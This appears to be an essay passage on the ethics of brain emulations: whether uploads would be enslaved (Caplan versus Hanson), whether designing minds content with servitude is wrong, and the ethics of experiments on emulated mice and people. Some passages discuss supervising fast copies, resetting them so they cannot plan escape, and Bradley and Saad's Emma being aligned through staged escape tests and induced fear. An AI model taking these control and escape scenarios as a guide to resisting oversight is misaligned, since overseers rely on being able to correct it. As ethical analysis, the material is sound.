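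Copying also gives the owner information that earlier slaveholders lacked. Harsh threats are wasteful if an owner doesn't know what his slaves can do. If he sets a quota that only the best tenth can meet and kills everyone who misses it, he loses nine-tenths of his workforce. But someone with a scan of an accountant could start thirty copies, tell them that their lives depend on their speed, and time them on the same set of accounts. If they typically finish in 20 hours, he knows that later copies can too, and he can threaten them with horrible pain if they take much longer. He would have to use a typical time rather than the best one, because the times of identical copies would vary partly by luck.

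Caplan sees little reason for human control to weaken as the upload economy grows, because treating uploads kindly would cost more and more, and docile workers wouldn't organise a revolt.

Hanson argues in his book that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, because employers rarely use it. Caplan answers on Econlib that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit, and who would soon leave an employer who tortured them. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. But Soviet spies had also given them details of the American bomb, so it's hard to tell how much the fear contributed.

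Still, Caplan doesn't regard his forecast as a moral disaster. He doubts that uploads would be conscious, and if they aren't, he calls the result "a great outcome", with humans rich and safe and the uploads suffering no more than paper in a shredder. One reader objected that threats of pain would work only on a copy that can feel pain. But they would also work on a copy that only behaves as if it can, so Caplan isn't strictly contradicting himself.

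### Pain, actions and income

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his own blog. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which an owner can combine in different ways. He describes four packages:

| Package | Who controls what | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the work closely, takes the income and threatens pain. | Galley rowing, mining, picking cotton |
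| Mixed control | The slave decides many details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status. | Domestic service, skilled and complex work |
| Debt | The debtor chooses job and home but owes fixed payments or a share of income. | Sharecropping, some slaves in southern cities |
| Ransom | The slave or the slave's associates buy the rights back, often on credit. | Purchase of freedom |

The most profitable package depends on the job. An overseer can weigh a sack of cotton, but he can't easily tell whether a lawyer has thought hard enough about a clause, and a frightened lawyer may hide her mistakes. Hanson expects most upload jobs to be complex, so he expects full control to be inefficient in most of them, though he allows that it may suit a few. He thinks mixed control or debt would usually motivate people better, and that owning the worker would add little to either.

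He worries too little about debt. He estimates that about 0.3% of the world's people are slaves today, and says most of them are in debt bondage. Suppose a copy starts life owing two years' running costs for its training. If it earns 10% above subsistence and saves all the surplus, it needs 20 years to repay an interest-free loan. At 5% interest per subjective year, the interest equals the whole surplus, so the copy never gets out of debt. This can happen without anyone hurting the copy. As with Alonzo Bailey's advance, the important question is what the lender may do if the copy stops working.

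In Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tells Caplan that free workers would have an advantage over slaves whether or not owners chose extremely docile people. Owners would make docility a top priority only if uploads rebelled often and did a lot of damage, which would make slaves expensive to keep. If owners avoided this problem by choosing extremely docile people, the slaves would be worse at work that takes initiative or persuasion. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson adds that the most productive people he knows aren't remotely robot-like.

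This works well against Caplan's claim that uploads would have little human personality. It works less well against a milder kind of selection, because someone can be inventive without ever asking whom the work is for, and many employers would like to copy such a person. When Hanson researched slave prices in the American South, he found no data on docility, but he did find that buyers paid more for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, and being unlikely to run away is close to being docile. Neither man changed his mind, and when they debated in New York that October, Caplan still held that people would scan only the most docile, according to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*.

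### Volunteers and the first stolen copy

Hanson also argues that slavery would be hard to start. Early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will, he writes in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias. He expects them to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery, who would be unlikely to agree to become slaves.

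They might, however, agree to terms that enslave their copies. A reader in the online reading group discussion *Superintelligence 18* points out that some people wouldn't identify with their copies and so would ask for few assurances about them. Ruth, who keeps the whole fee, could sign such a licence without being especially wicked.

Hanson himself concedes something more damaging, that if slavery is legal and somebody enslaves even one productive upload, copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. Slaveholders used to get more slaves through wars, raids or births, but with uploads they would need only one file. That file could be stolen, as in "Lena", and Hanson's 1994 article warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working. Even a thousand willing volunteers would therefore be little protection against slavery. Hanson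 accepts that supply would matter far less than it used to, and rests his case on demand, specifically whether owners would find slaves more useful than free workers.

### What Hanson got wrong about past slavery

Robin Hanson's case draws on history, and an economic historian found mistakes in it. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) admits to having no idea what an em is and comments only on the past. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the actual share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina.

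Slaves were a majority in South Carolina, which had a commercial economy that sold its crops on world markets. Market competition can therefore coexist with slavery on a very large scale. This matters because Hanson cites the rarity of slavery as a reason not to expect it among uploads. The example doesn't prove Caplan's prediction that most uploads would be slaves, since much of the work in South Carolina was in the fields, where Hanson agrees that full control can be profitable.

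Hansen also questions Hanson's remarks on credit. Hanson suggests that southern owners may have kept slaves rather than turning them into debtors because credit markets failed, though he thinks it more likely that full control of workers was especially productive on plantations. Hansen says historians have studied at length the well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves. This makes the South an awkward example for Hanson, who lists better credit markets among the trends that discourage slavery.

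The other corrections concern claims that make slavery look less harmful. Hanson writes that white men fathered only 1 or 2% of slave babies and that the "sex story" is overrated. Hansen replies that nobody knows the figure. As many as 10% of former slaves interviewed by African Americans said their father was white. Even 1 or 2% could mean that a large share of owners had fathered an enslaved child, because most slaves lived on plantations with 15 or more people. Hanson's wording also suggests that indentured servitude is equivalent to slavery, but Hansen knows of no historian who regards it that way.

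### An owner who looks in once a day

Fast uploads would be hard for a human to supervise. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day is 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. If the owner goes home at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday, his workers have been alone for more than seven years by their own time. Even in the 30 seconds he spends checking a screen, they work a full eight-hour day.

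Peter McCluskey made this point in a comment on Caplan's post. He compared the workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and said their situation hardly looked like the ones in which slavery typically worked well. He also doubted that owners could learn as much from tests as Caplan supposes, because tests help only if tasks are uniform and stay that way for years. The thirty accountants can all do the same accounts, but nobody knows how long it should take to design a new kind of bridge until an engineer has done it, and by then the owner no longer needs the others to design it.

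An owner can get around this by pausing the copies while he reads their reports, though he could hardly check 2.7 years of work in an hour. He can also use ordinary software, which can count finished tax returns at any speed but may not be able to judge whether a design is good. Or he can have other uploads supervise at the same speed as the workers. If each supervisor watches ten people, 1,000 workers need 100 supervisors, with ten more above them and one at the top, for a total of 111.

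The person at the top then runs the place for years between the owner's visits. McCluskey expects upload managers to feel for their workers as human managers do, and he thinks a firm under close human control would be too static to compete with one that gives its managers discretion. But a manager with discretion could be cruel. Plantations had enslaved drivers who forced other slaves to work. Given the arithmetic, humans are unlikely to run a fast slave economy by direct inspection, but uploads could run one for them or for themselves.

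The owner could also reset the accountant every subjective morning to a state he has already tested. It would then never have time to plan an escape, even if he rarely checked on it, but it would also never learn anything. When a reader suggested switching a copy off after each task, Hanson answered that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. Resetting would therefore appeal to the owner most for short, repetitive work, which is also the easiest to supervise.

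### The danger may come before wages fall

Hanson's forecast of low wages gives him a stronger argument than monitoring does. If running a copy costs £1 an hour and a free copy earns £1.10, an owner who pays only the running costs saves just 10p an hour. If his slaves do less than about 91% as much work as free copies, he loses money. The 111 supervisors would cost him about 11p an hour per worker, more than the whole saving, though free workers need managers too, so only the extra supervisors count against slavery.

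A reader of Hanson's post makes the same argument with a margin of 0.1%, which even trivial monitoring costs would use up. He cites a model by the economist Evsey Domar, in which employers gain little from owning workers when labour is so plentiful that free people will work for subsistence. Slavery could still be profitable at such wages if fear made people produce more. Caplan believes it does, but Hanson doubts this for complex work.

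At the start, though, wages would be high. If a copy costs £1 an hour to run and free lawyers earn £25, an owner saves £24 an hour by using a slave. Even if the slave does only half as much work, the owner pays £2 for work that would cost £25 on the market. Caplan says that workers' credible threat to quit has massive effects on who gets the money, and in this case he is clearly right.

The temptation to enslave uploads would probably be greatest early on, before copying had made labour cheap. Later, it would also be strong in any trade where something kept wages high. A minimum wage for uploads, or a limit on the number of copies, would help those who obtained it but also make it more profitable to run stolen copies in secret.

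### Voluntary slaves and short lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar economy in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter covers multipolar scenarios, in which many powers compete and none is in charge after advanced machine intelligence arrives. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks digital workers might be much like slaves, even if not literally so, and people might select them for liking their situation. This would be cheaper than Caplan's version, because willing workers need no threats and few guards.

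Readers in the group disagreed about whether employers would go further and select people willing to hand over everything they earned. One called the idea fanciful. Another argued that people facing starvation might agree even to extensive changes to their minds. The reply was that people near subsistence have little to hand over, so employers needn't bother selecting for this. Employers would still want people who work hard and don't mind doing so, whoever legally owns them. The summary lists several reasons such people might be happy, including selection for enjoying work and freedom from injury, but leaves the question open. Even if they were happy, whoever made them that way might still have wronged them.

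Bostrom also expects many short lives. Because copies would be cheap, it would often be convenient to start one for a task and turn it off afterwards, which in a sense kills a person. Low wages make this worse, since a copy paid 10% above subsistence earns only enough in four hours of work to run for 24 more minutes at the same speed. An employer who keeps it running after that has to pay costs that a competitor who deletes its copies avoids. Copies would face this pressure even without cruelty or ownership, because a free copy with no savings would also stop running when its money ran out, unless someone stored its state.

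Bostrom suggests that artificial minds might eventually stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them earn a living. If they also replaced humans, an advanced civilisation would carry on with nobody there to benefit. Caplan already thinks uploads wouldn't be conscious, but he considers his outcome great because humans would be rich and safe, whereas in this scenario there would be no humans left.

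### Profitable and permissible

Hanson says he asks what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Caplan also makes a prediction, but neither prediction shows that owning a copy is permissible. Someone could accept every step of Caplan's argument, believe that uploads are conscious, and conclude that we should ban uploading. His "great outcome" follows from his view of consciousness, not from the economics.

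Hanson describes slavery as sometimes locally efficient if one ignores its wider social costs. He thinks that slaves on plantations plausibly produced more under threat of pain, even if their own wellbeing was lower. "Efficient" in this sense describes how much work people produce, regardless of whether they agreed to do it, so an arrangement can be efficient and still be monstrous.

Hanson thinks the full-control package is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other packages don't seem strongly objectionable when they result from free choices. That condition is essential. A skilled slave who sets her own hours and keeps part of her earnings has a better life than a galley rower, but she is still a slave if she never chose her owner and he can sell her tomorrow. Mixed control makes ownership more bearable and often more profitable, which may help it last.

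Even if Hanson is right that most uploads would be free, a large number could still be slaves. Caplan writes of trillions of uploads. If there were one trillion, and 0.3% of them were slaves, the share Hanson estimates for humans today, there would be three billion enslaved uploads.

Profitability affects how hard a ban would be to enforce. If Hanson is right that free copies usually do better work, most firms would lose nothing by obeying the ban. If Caplan is right, every firm that obeyed would lose money to competitors that didn't, and inspectors would have to find slaves who live through years of work between inspections and leave no trace once deleted.

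## Is it wrong to make a mind content with its task?

Suppose an inspector visits a company that runs uploaded accountants and talks to each of them in private. They all say they love preparing tax returns and don't want to do anything else. They are sincere, and nobody has threatened them. Whether the company has wronged them depends largely on how they came to feel this way.

### Four ways to get a willing accountant

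The company may have found contented workers by choosing whom to copy, without changing anyone's wishes. It could scan an accountant who does her neighbours' tax returns for fun, and then run copies of her, who would love the work because she does. The copies may have other complaints, but there is no more reason to distrust their enthusiasm than hers.

Choosing among running copies is harder to justify. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes giving thousands or millions of copies of one person different kinds of education, building the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest, which would leave only the selected copies for an inspector to meet.

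Training can also make a copy enjoy its work. People often come to enjoy a job as they get better at it, and a piano teacher doesn't wrong a pupil who learns to love scales. But the pupil can notice what the lessons are doing to her and quit. If a copy quits, the company can reset it to its state before the training and try another method.

With editing, the operator skips the lessons and directly changes the strengths of some synapses. A copy who found tax dull at noon finds it absorbing five minutes later, though nobody has given her a reason to change her mind.

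Programmers might instead design a new mind that has wanted to do tax returns from its first moment. It would have no memories of another life and no earlier wishes to override. The main philosophical defence of contented servants is about minds like this one, but a company could easily use that defence for copies to which it doesn't apply.

### Resets and imaginary holidays

A company can also keep a copy willing without changing what she values. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma does many clerical tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so OpenMind can keep putting her back into that state. It also resets her instead of letting her sleep, because running a sleeping worker costs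 money.

Emma's readiness to work after a holiday is her own, but she never had the holiday. If a company resets a copy of Ruth every Sunday night, she may be cheerful every Monday and still have exactly the values she had when she was scanned. She would probably be horrified to learn that she had lived the same Monday 200 times. Her cheerful answer to the inspector therefore counts for little until somebody tells her the real date and how often the company has reset her.

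Telling a copy the truth is a weaker test of an edit, because she may learn exactly how the operator made her love tax returns and still love them.

### Copies that put the group first

The contented workers most valuable to an employer would probably be those who don't mind being temporary. Shulman's paper is mainly about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

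One advantage of such a group is that it never has to use a tired worker. Suppose an upload works eight hours a day at three-quarters of its best. A computer that runs it round the clock gets the equivalent of six hours a day at its best. The group could instead save the upload's state at its best moment, run a copy from that state for an hour, delete that copy and start another. It would then get 24 hours a day, four times as much, and would delete 8,760 copies a year. Shulman expects gains of several times for tasks that take less than about an hour, and points out that self-concerned copies would try to escape.

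Early deletion also prevents copies from coming to care about different things, as they might if they lived for years. If copies agree to stop after a short time, the group can test one saved state thoroughly and then run any number of copies from it, trusting their motives.

Shulman doesn't think anyone would have to create this willingness from nothing. Some people already agree with Parfit that continuity matters more than identity, and they might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. The survey didn't ask about sibling copies, which would be a harder test. Other people might care about survival in the ordinary way and still put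 a cause first, as soldiers do.

Training could then strengthen these attitudes. Even someone who cares only about her own successors has a reason to want this training. If she will become two copies and cares equally about both, she will get more of what she wants when each copy cares as much about the other as about itself.

Someone who dies for a cause they share, as a member of a lifeboat crew might, is not a slave. The superorganism is troubling because it uses deletion to stop its members from reconsidering. A soldier who volunteers at 20 may be a pacifist by 40, but a copy that lasts an hour has no time to change its mind that way. The copy may be sincerely willing, but the group has made sure that its willingness is never seriously tested.

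Such copies could also be dangerous to everyone else. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the losses as normal turnover because it can replace them from saved states once it has new hardware. He also suggests that rival states could let each other's copies in to inspect for treaty violations, since regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking secrets home.

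### Petersen's defence of designed servants

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person out of metal or flesh with almost any basic desires. He asks which of its buttons it would be wrong to press.

Petersen imagines a machine that makes people at the press of a button. The first button makes an ordinary baby, and he considers pressing it not much worse than IVF. Another makes someone who isn't tempted by tobacco, or who is unusually fond of mathematics. Parents already work hard to bring up their children that way. One might object that such a person isn't free, because somebody else chose her desires. Petersen answers that natural selection could one day produce people with the same desires, and the machine could build an exact duplicate of one of them. It would be odd if the evolved person were free and her duplicate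 were not.

The later buttons make a person who likes nothing better than making others happy, and finally a servant who adores clean laundry. Yet she is doing what she wants, and pressing the button didn't thwart any wish of hers, because she didn't exist before. We didn't choose our own taste for sugar or sex either. Labrador retrievers enjoy fetching because people bred them to, and it would be unkind to stop them.

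Petersen (2007) doesn't mean to defend slavery in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He takes slavery to require work against the worker's will, which is a narrower definition than the Slavery Convention's, based on ownership. But he also doubts that anyone can own a person, and says that a servant made to love doing laundry must be free to leave if she reasons her way out of that desire. If her makers don't treat her as property and let her leave, she isn't a slave under either definition. Petersen thinks they would also have a duty to give her dirty clothes to wash, even if people stopped wearing clothes.

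A life of laundry may still seem wasted. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Petersen replies that a laundry lover who had tried both might prefer laundry to Shakespeare, or might turn to Shakespeare after doing as much laundry as she wanted. Even if her life is a lesser one, making a sculptor instead would have created somebody else, so she can't complain that she missed out (the non-identity problem again). It may be wrong to make her instead of the sculptor, but it's harder to see why it would be wrong to make her as well. A rule against ever adding a worthwhile life that falls short of the best would imply that we should also regret the birth of every dolphin.

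Petersen acknowledges that this step is controversial. It is the main step towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent lives. He also admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something about designed servants is "ethically fishy".

The row of buttons makes the change look more gradual than it is. Immunity to tobacco benefits the person who has it, but a passion for other people's laundry mostly benefits other people. Neither button thwarts an existing desire, but the designer's reasons are completely different in the two cases, and several of his critics object to that change.

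### A nanny and a solar probe

Mark Walker, whose type/token view would make every copy Ruth, earlier wrote about designed servants in his 2006 essay *Mary Poppins 3000s of the World Unite*. His example is a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after two children, Jack and Jill. Once activated, it hurries to their house and begs for the job. Walker calls it a happy slave because its makers have robbed it of the ability to choose its own plan of life.

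Petersen would reply that the nanny is as free as anyone else who starts life with strong desires. It can reflect on them and give them up, as Gandhi could refuse food. The family isn't using the nanny merely as a means, because looking after the children is the nanny's own goal as well as the family's.

That is a good answer to the general charge, but Jack and Jill will grow up. A family can find more clothes for a mind that loves doing laundry, but it can't make Jack a small child again once he is 30. The nanny might then live for centuries with a highest goal that it can't pursue. Its designers could have made it fond of children in general, which would have suited the family just as well and left the nanny something to do afterwards. Failing to do so would show that they hadn't considered the nanny's interests.

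In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if we build a mind with the moral standing of a human being, satisfying its desires is not enough. They think we should also give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones we chose for it. In a passage that Bradley and Saad quote, they describe Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose designers made it long to plunge into the sun. It sends back its last observations in ecstasy as it dissolves. It knows why it feels this way and is delighted about it.

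Petersen can agree that building Sun Probe is wrong, because he rules out designing people to crave dangerous tasks. But the rest of his argument doesn't seem to support that exclusion. The probe had no earlier wishes for anyone to thwart, it gets exactly what it wants, and if a lifetime of laundry is worth adding to the world, a short ecstatic life seems to be too. He also rules out lives that are predictably miserable, but the probe isn't miserable. Schwitzgebel and Garza's appeal to self-respect explains the exclusion better. On their view, the probe should value its own life highly, and if it would sacrifice that life for a trivial measurement, its designers have given it a false idea of its worth.

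Schwitzgebel and Garza also disagree with Petersen about freedom, though less than it first seems. Petersen accepts that a servant must be able to revise her desires, but he is content if she is about as unlikely to do so as one of us is to give up food or sex. Schwitzgebel and Garza want designers to make such revision a real possibility. The freedom to revise her desires isn't much use to a person whose designer has made her dread doing so.

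### Manipulation and autonomy

In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), Bartek Chomański concedes to Petersen that building artificial servants might do more good than harm, and that the servants could be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy. He objects instead to the conduct of their makers, who he thinks can't avoid showing something close to the vice of manipulativeness.

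Petersen's best reply is that the maker didn't manipulate the servant, because there was nobody to manipulate before the servant existed. In his 2007 paper he is also impatient with objections from virtue, because calling something vicious doesn't explain what is wrong with it. But calling the maker manipulative is fairly specific. If a father raised his daughter from birth to enjoy nursing him, purely to save the cost of a nurse, she might be happy and even glad to exist, but most of us would think badly of him and could say why. The charge works better as a criticism of the maker than as a complaint the servant could bring, and like Kavka's rule, it depends on the maker's motive.

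Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would wrongly violate their autonomy. Petersen again answers with the duplicate, since two people alike in every detail must be equally able to think and choose. In debates about free will, Alfred Mele imagines a similar case, in which a goddess assembles a zygote so that the man it grows into will do one particular thing thirty years later. Many philosophers say he is as free as a man whose identical zygote arose by chance.

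One can accept that and still see a difference between the two men. They have the same abilities, but one is carrying out a plan that somebody else made for her own purposes. Whether this reduces his autonomy depends on whether autonomy is only about what a person can do, or also about whose purposes shaped him. If a designed accountant knows how her makers chose her tastes, and can really leave and find other work, any loss of autonomy doesn't seem grave. If the makers also arranged that leaving would never cross her mind, they are still controlling her.

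### Deltas, deferential wives and sour grapes

Comparisons with humans are useful here as long as they involve the same method of producing contentment. In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley describes a society that manufactures its lower castes. Nurses let Delta babies crawl towards books and flowers, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they hate both. Petersen treats the Deltas as a fair example of engineered human servants. But he defends only desires a person has from the start, and these babies already exist and like the flowers before the nurses shock them, so his defence doesn't cover the shocks.

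Huxley's factory also starves lower-caste embryos of oxygen to make them stupid. Much of our disgust at the castes comes from this damage to children, but a designer could make a mind that loves laundry and is still brilliant. The comparison with designed minds is stronger for Huxley's Betas, who are reasonably clever and learn in their sleep to be glad they are Betas.

Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) describes a Deferential Wife who is happy and proud to serve her husband, and who dresses, entertains and moves house to suit him. Hill thinks her failing is that she doesn't properly understand or value her own moral rights, not that she is devoted. This suggests that the inspector should ask the contented accountants whether they may refuse. An accountant who says it isn't her place to refuse is servile, however much she enjoys the work, while one who answers "I suppose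 so, but why would I?" isn't. Petersen's laundry lover could pass this test if her makers had taught her that she counts as much as they do.

The literature on adaptive preferences starts from people whose options are poor. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen discusses a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. The widows were very unlikely to be that much healthier. They had probably learned to expect little, so their reports were poor evidence of their health.

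A copy that can't leave its computer may learn to want only to prepare tax returns because it can't have anything else. We could test this by giving it savings, friends and a year off, then seeing whether it came back to the work. A mind designed for the work is different because it never had other desires to give up. It would probably come back as keen as ever, and so would a thoroughly edited copy, so the test can't show whether anyone has wronged them.

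This reasoning could be used to explain away anyone's happiness. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised people who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation, when it may be good evidence that their lives are going well. Similarly, a copy's contentment with preparing tax returns shouldn't be dismissed if she already loved the work before anyone scanned her. There should be a specific reason to doubt it, such as an employer having controlled her options or had access to her synapses.

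### Emma's ten million years

Nobody has a Person-o-Matic, so anyone who wants a contented mind will have to make it by trial and error. Bradley and Saad use Emma, a brain emulation, to show what this might look like. They argue that aligning an AI system, or giving it goals that fit human values, could easily involve mistreating it if it merits moral consideration. They use an emulation because people have no such product to defend yet and can judge its treatment more fairly.

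Emma begins as an incoherent average of many brains. OpenMind adjusts her over millions of subjective years until she can think clearly, then stages tests in which she seems to have escaped. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and changes her. It makes her feel stress or fear when she has thoughts it doesn't want, until she stops having them. By the end she holds her values deeply and they feel like her own, and if the inspector met her then, she would say how happy she was to be filing taxes.

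Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs: creating Emma for use, destroying earlier versions, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and giving her no political voice. They conclude that a strong presumption holds against making systems like Emma until somebody solves these problems. They don't say that every emulation would suffer all ten wrongs, or that ethical alignment is impossible.

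OpenMind can't make up for Emma's suffering by giving later versions of her a great deal of pleasure. Having once backed a colleague's pay rise doesn't excuse punching her, and being kind to a stranger certainly doesn't. Many of the Emmas who suffered are gone by the time the pleasure begins. It is also a weak excuse that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, because companies that all reason this way create the race themselves.

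The problem remains even if we doubt that Emma is conscious. One stage of her alignment takes about 10 million subjective years, or 125,000 lives of 80 years. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1%, the expected total is 1,250 human lifetimes of this treatment. This calculation is crude, but airlines have to take much smaller risks seriously.

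This doesn't refute Petersen's argument about buttons, but it makes the argument much less useful in practice. Even if creating a mind that loves its work from the first moment wrongs nobody, the company may have wronged thousands of other minds while developing it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson would avoid this problem by building only servants that aren't persons, since she thinks it would be wrong to build robots to whom we owe personhood. That is sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to run a faithful copy of an accountant.

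### Why edited copies are different

Petersen never claimed to defend editing people. In 2007 he said it was uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected, a practice he called post-identity modification.

A company might answer that it edits the scan before starting it. A stored scan has no experiences, so nobody is there to object, and the copy has loved doing tax returns since she first woke. On this argument, she is just like somebody made by the Person-o-Matic.

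But a patient under deep anaesthetic has no experiences either, and a surgeon who rewired her to enjoy cleaning his house would wrong her. The company can reply that the patient was going to wake up anyway, whereas it would never have started the scan without the edit. This reply fails if every copy is Ruth, because the edit then overrides what Ruth wants for herself. It works better if no copy is Ruth, since the edited copy is then somebody new.

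Even so, the edited copy is in a very different position from the laundry lover, whose passion fits the rest of her mind. The copy wakes up with Ruth's memories of a husband, a half-written novel and a promise to visit her sister, and finds that she would rather do tax returns. Her new passion competes with commitments that came with those memories and that she has no reason to give up.

The operator could remove the conflict by making her care less about the husband and the novel too. Each edit would make her a better worker and less like Ruth. If he went far enough, there might be so little of Ruth left that Petersen's defence of new minds would apply. But the company wanted a copy of Ruth for her twenty years of experience, and good judgement about clients is hard to separate from caring what happens to them. The company can't fairly benefit from her past while treating the copy as a new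 mind.

The duplicate argument doesn't excuse the company either. Suppose a machine built, by coincidence, a mind exactly like the edited copy. By Petersen's reasoning, the two would be equally free. Yet he would still call it wrong to edit a running copy of Ruth against her will, because the edit wrongs the person she was before it, however free she is afterwards.

### Marco's decision

Perhaps the company should ask for the mind's consent first. Bradley and Saad see a start-up problem with asking Emma, because the process that shapes her has to begin before she can agree to anything. A copy of an adult doesn't have that problem, since she can understand the proposal once she has recovered from the shock of waking up in a machine.

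Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is a good test of such consent. It is about digients, digital beings that begin as virtual pets and are raised by their owners for years, almost as children. The software they depend on has become obsolete, and the few remaining owners can't afford to adapt it. A company called Binary Desire offers to pay in exchange for copies of the digients, which it would edit to enjoy sex and grow attached to its customers. One digient, Marco, wants to accept. His owner, Derek, must decide whether Marco is mature enough to choose, and eventually lets him.

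Marco's reasons aren't foolish, because he and his friends need somewhere to live. But he will stay at home with Derek while a copy goes to the customers, just as Ruth goes home with the fee. Marco can agree to be copied, but as with Ruth's licence, the copy should decide for itself whether to be edited. It may well agree, since it was Marco a moment earlier.

The copy still can't know much about what it is agreeing to. Marco has never wanted sex, and the company can't show him what wanting it is like without editing him first. Asking the edited copy whether it is pleased won't help either, because the company has arranged for it to be pleased. It would give the same answer even if the decision had been terrible.

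These doubts can't rule out every change of desire. Some people take drugs to lose their craving for alcohol, and others spend years trying to like exercise. Elster distinguishes deliberately shaping one's own character in this way from the fox's sour grapes. In the novella, Derek's friend Ana considers taking a job that would require a drug to make her fond of another company's digients. Derek wants to spare her that, but he would find it hard to say she had no right to accept. If an adult human may alter her affections to earn a living, anyone who would deny a digital adult the same choice needs to give a reason.

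Whether it is wrong to make a mind content with its task may depend partly on how much the change takes away. Suppose a copy of Ruth agrees to an edit that makes bookkeeping mildly pleasant. She can still miss her sister, get bored and resign, so she can still judge the edit for herself. An edit that makes her devoted to one employer removes much of that ability. The company could keep a saved state from before the edit, but the edited copy would not want to go back, and restoring the old state would override the wishes of a person who is now happy.

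Binary Desire's edit creates something much closer to devotion than to a taste for bookkeeping. Its customers pay for a companion who stays because it loves them. Marco's copy could freely choose to become that companion, but the edit would make it very hard for the copy to choose to stop a year later.

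## When is an experiment on a digital mind wrong?

A laboratory might run a copy to test how a brain reacts to a new drug, or whether the emulation works at all. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) is the pioneering work on the ethics of this research. It covers animals as well as people, because researchers will probably emulate mice, which can't object to an experiment, long before they emulate people, who can.

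### Mice in software

To test a painkiller, a researcher may point a hot beam at a mouse's tail and time how long the mouse takes to flick its tail away. If an emulated mouse flicks its simulated tail in the same test, nobody can prove whether it felt pain. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, the researcher should assume that the emulation could have any mental property the original animal has and, in words that BioEdge quotes, "treat it correspondingly". An ethics committee that would refuse the test on a live mouse should therefore also refuse it on the emulation.

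The principle also entitles the emulated mouse to pain relief. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers. These could work better than real ones. A researcher may withhold morphine from a live mouse because the drug slows the gut and breathing and would spoil her results. In an emulation she could silence only the cells that carry pain signals, so she would have less excuse for leaving the mouse in pain, unless she was studying pain.

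One weakness of the principle is that emulations inherit the gaps in our protection of animals. The American Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover mice bred for research, and hardly anyone regulates what scientists do to flies. An unfinished emulation might also suffer in ways that no healthy mouse does. Some neurons dampen pain signals, and if the reconstruction missed them, the emulation could be in agony even in a comfortable simulated cage. So a researcher should treat the analogy with animals as a minimum and look for signs of distress that a live mouse wouldn't show.

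### The first people scanned

In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) imagines that you have the brain disease that killed your mother. Over five years, you watched her brain shrink in yearly scans, by 3.1% in one year. Your doctors can let the disease progress or help you die. They can also kill you by pumping glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through your blood vessels, and then store your brain in the cold in case somebody can one day emulate it.

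Sandberg compares a scan that destroys the brain to assisted suicide, according to Live Science. The comparison suggests similar safeguards, such as a waiting period and a doctor who has no interest in the outcome. Someone who asks for help to die, though, is deciding only about her own death. A volunteer for scanning can accept the risk of dying for nothing, but she also exposes an upload to the risk of waking up damaged and having to live with it.

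Early uploads could easily be damaged. Suppose Daniel, who is dying, volunteers to be uploaded, and his upload wakes unable to speak and apparently terrified. The laboratory could keep it running, try to repair it, pause it or delete it. Live Science reports that Sandberg raises a duty of care towards brain-damaged emulations, and MercatorNet adds that a computer virus could leave an upload schizophrenic or anorexic. If Daniel had come out of surgery in this state, his doctors couldn't discard him and try again with another patient.

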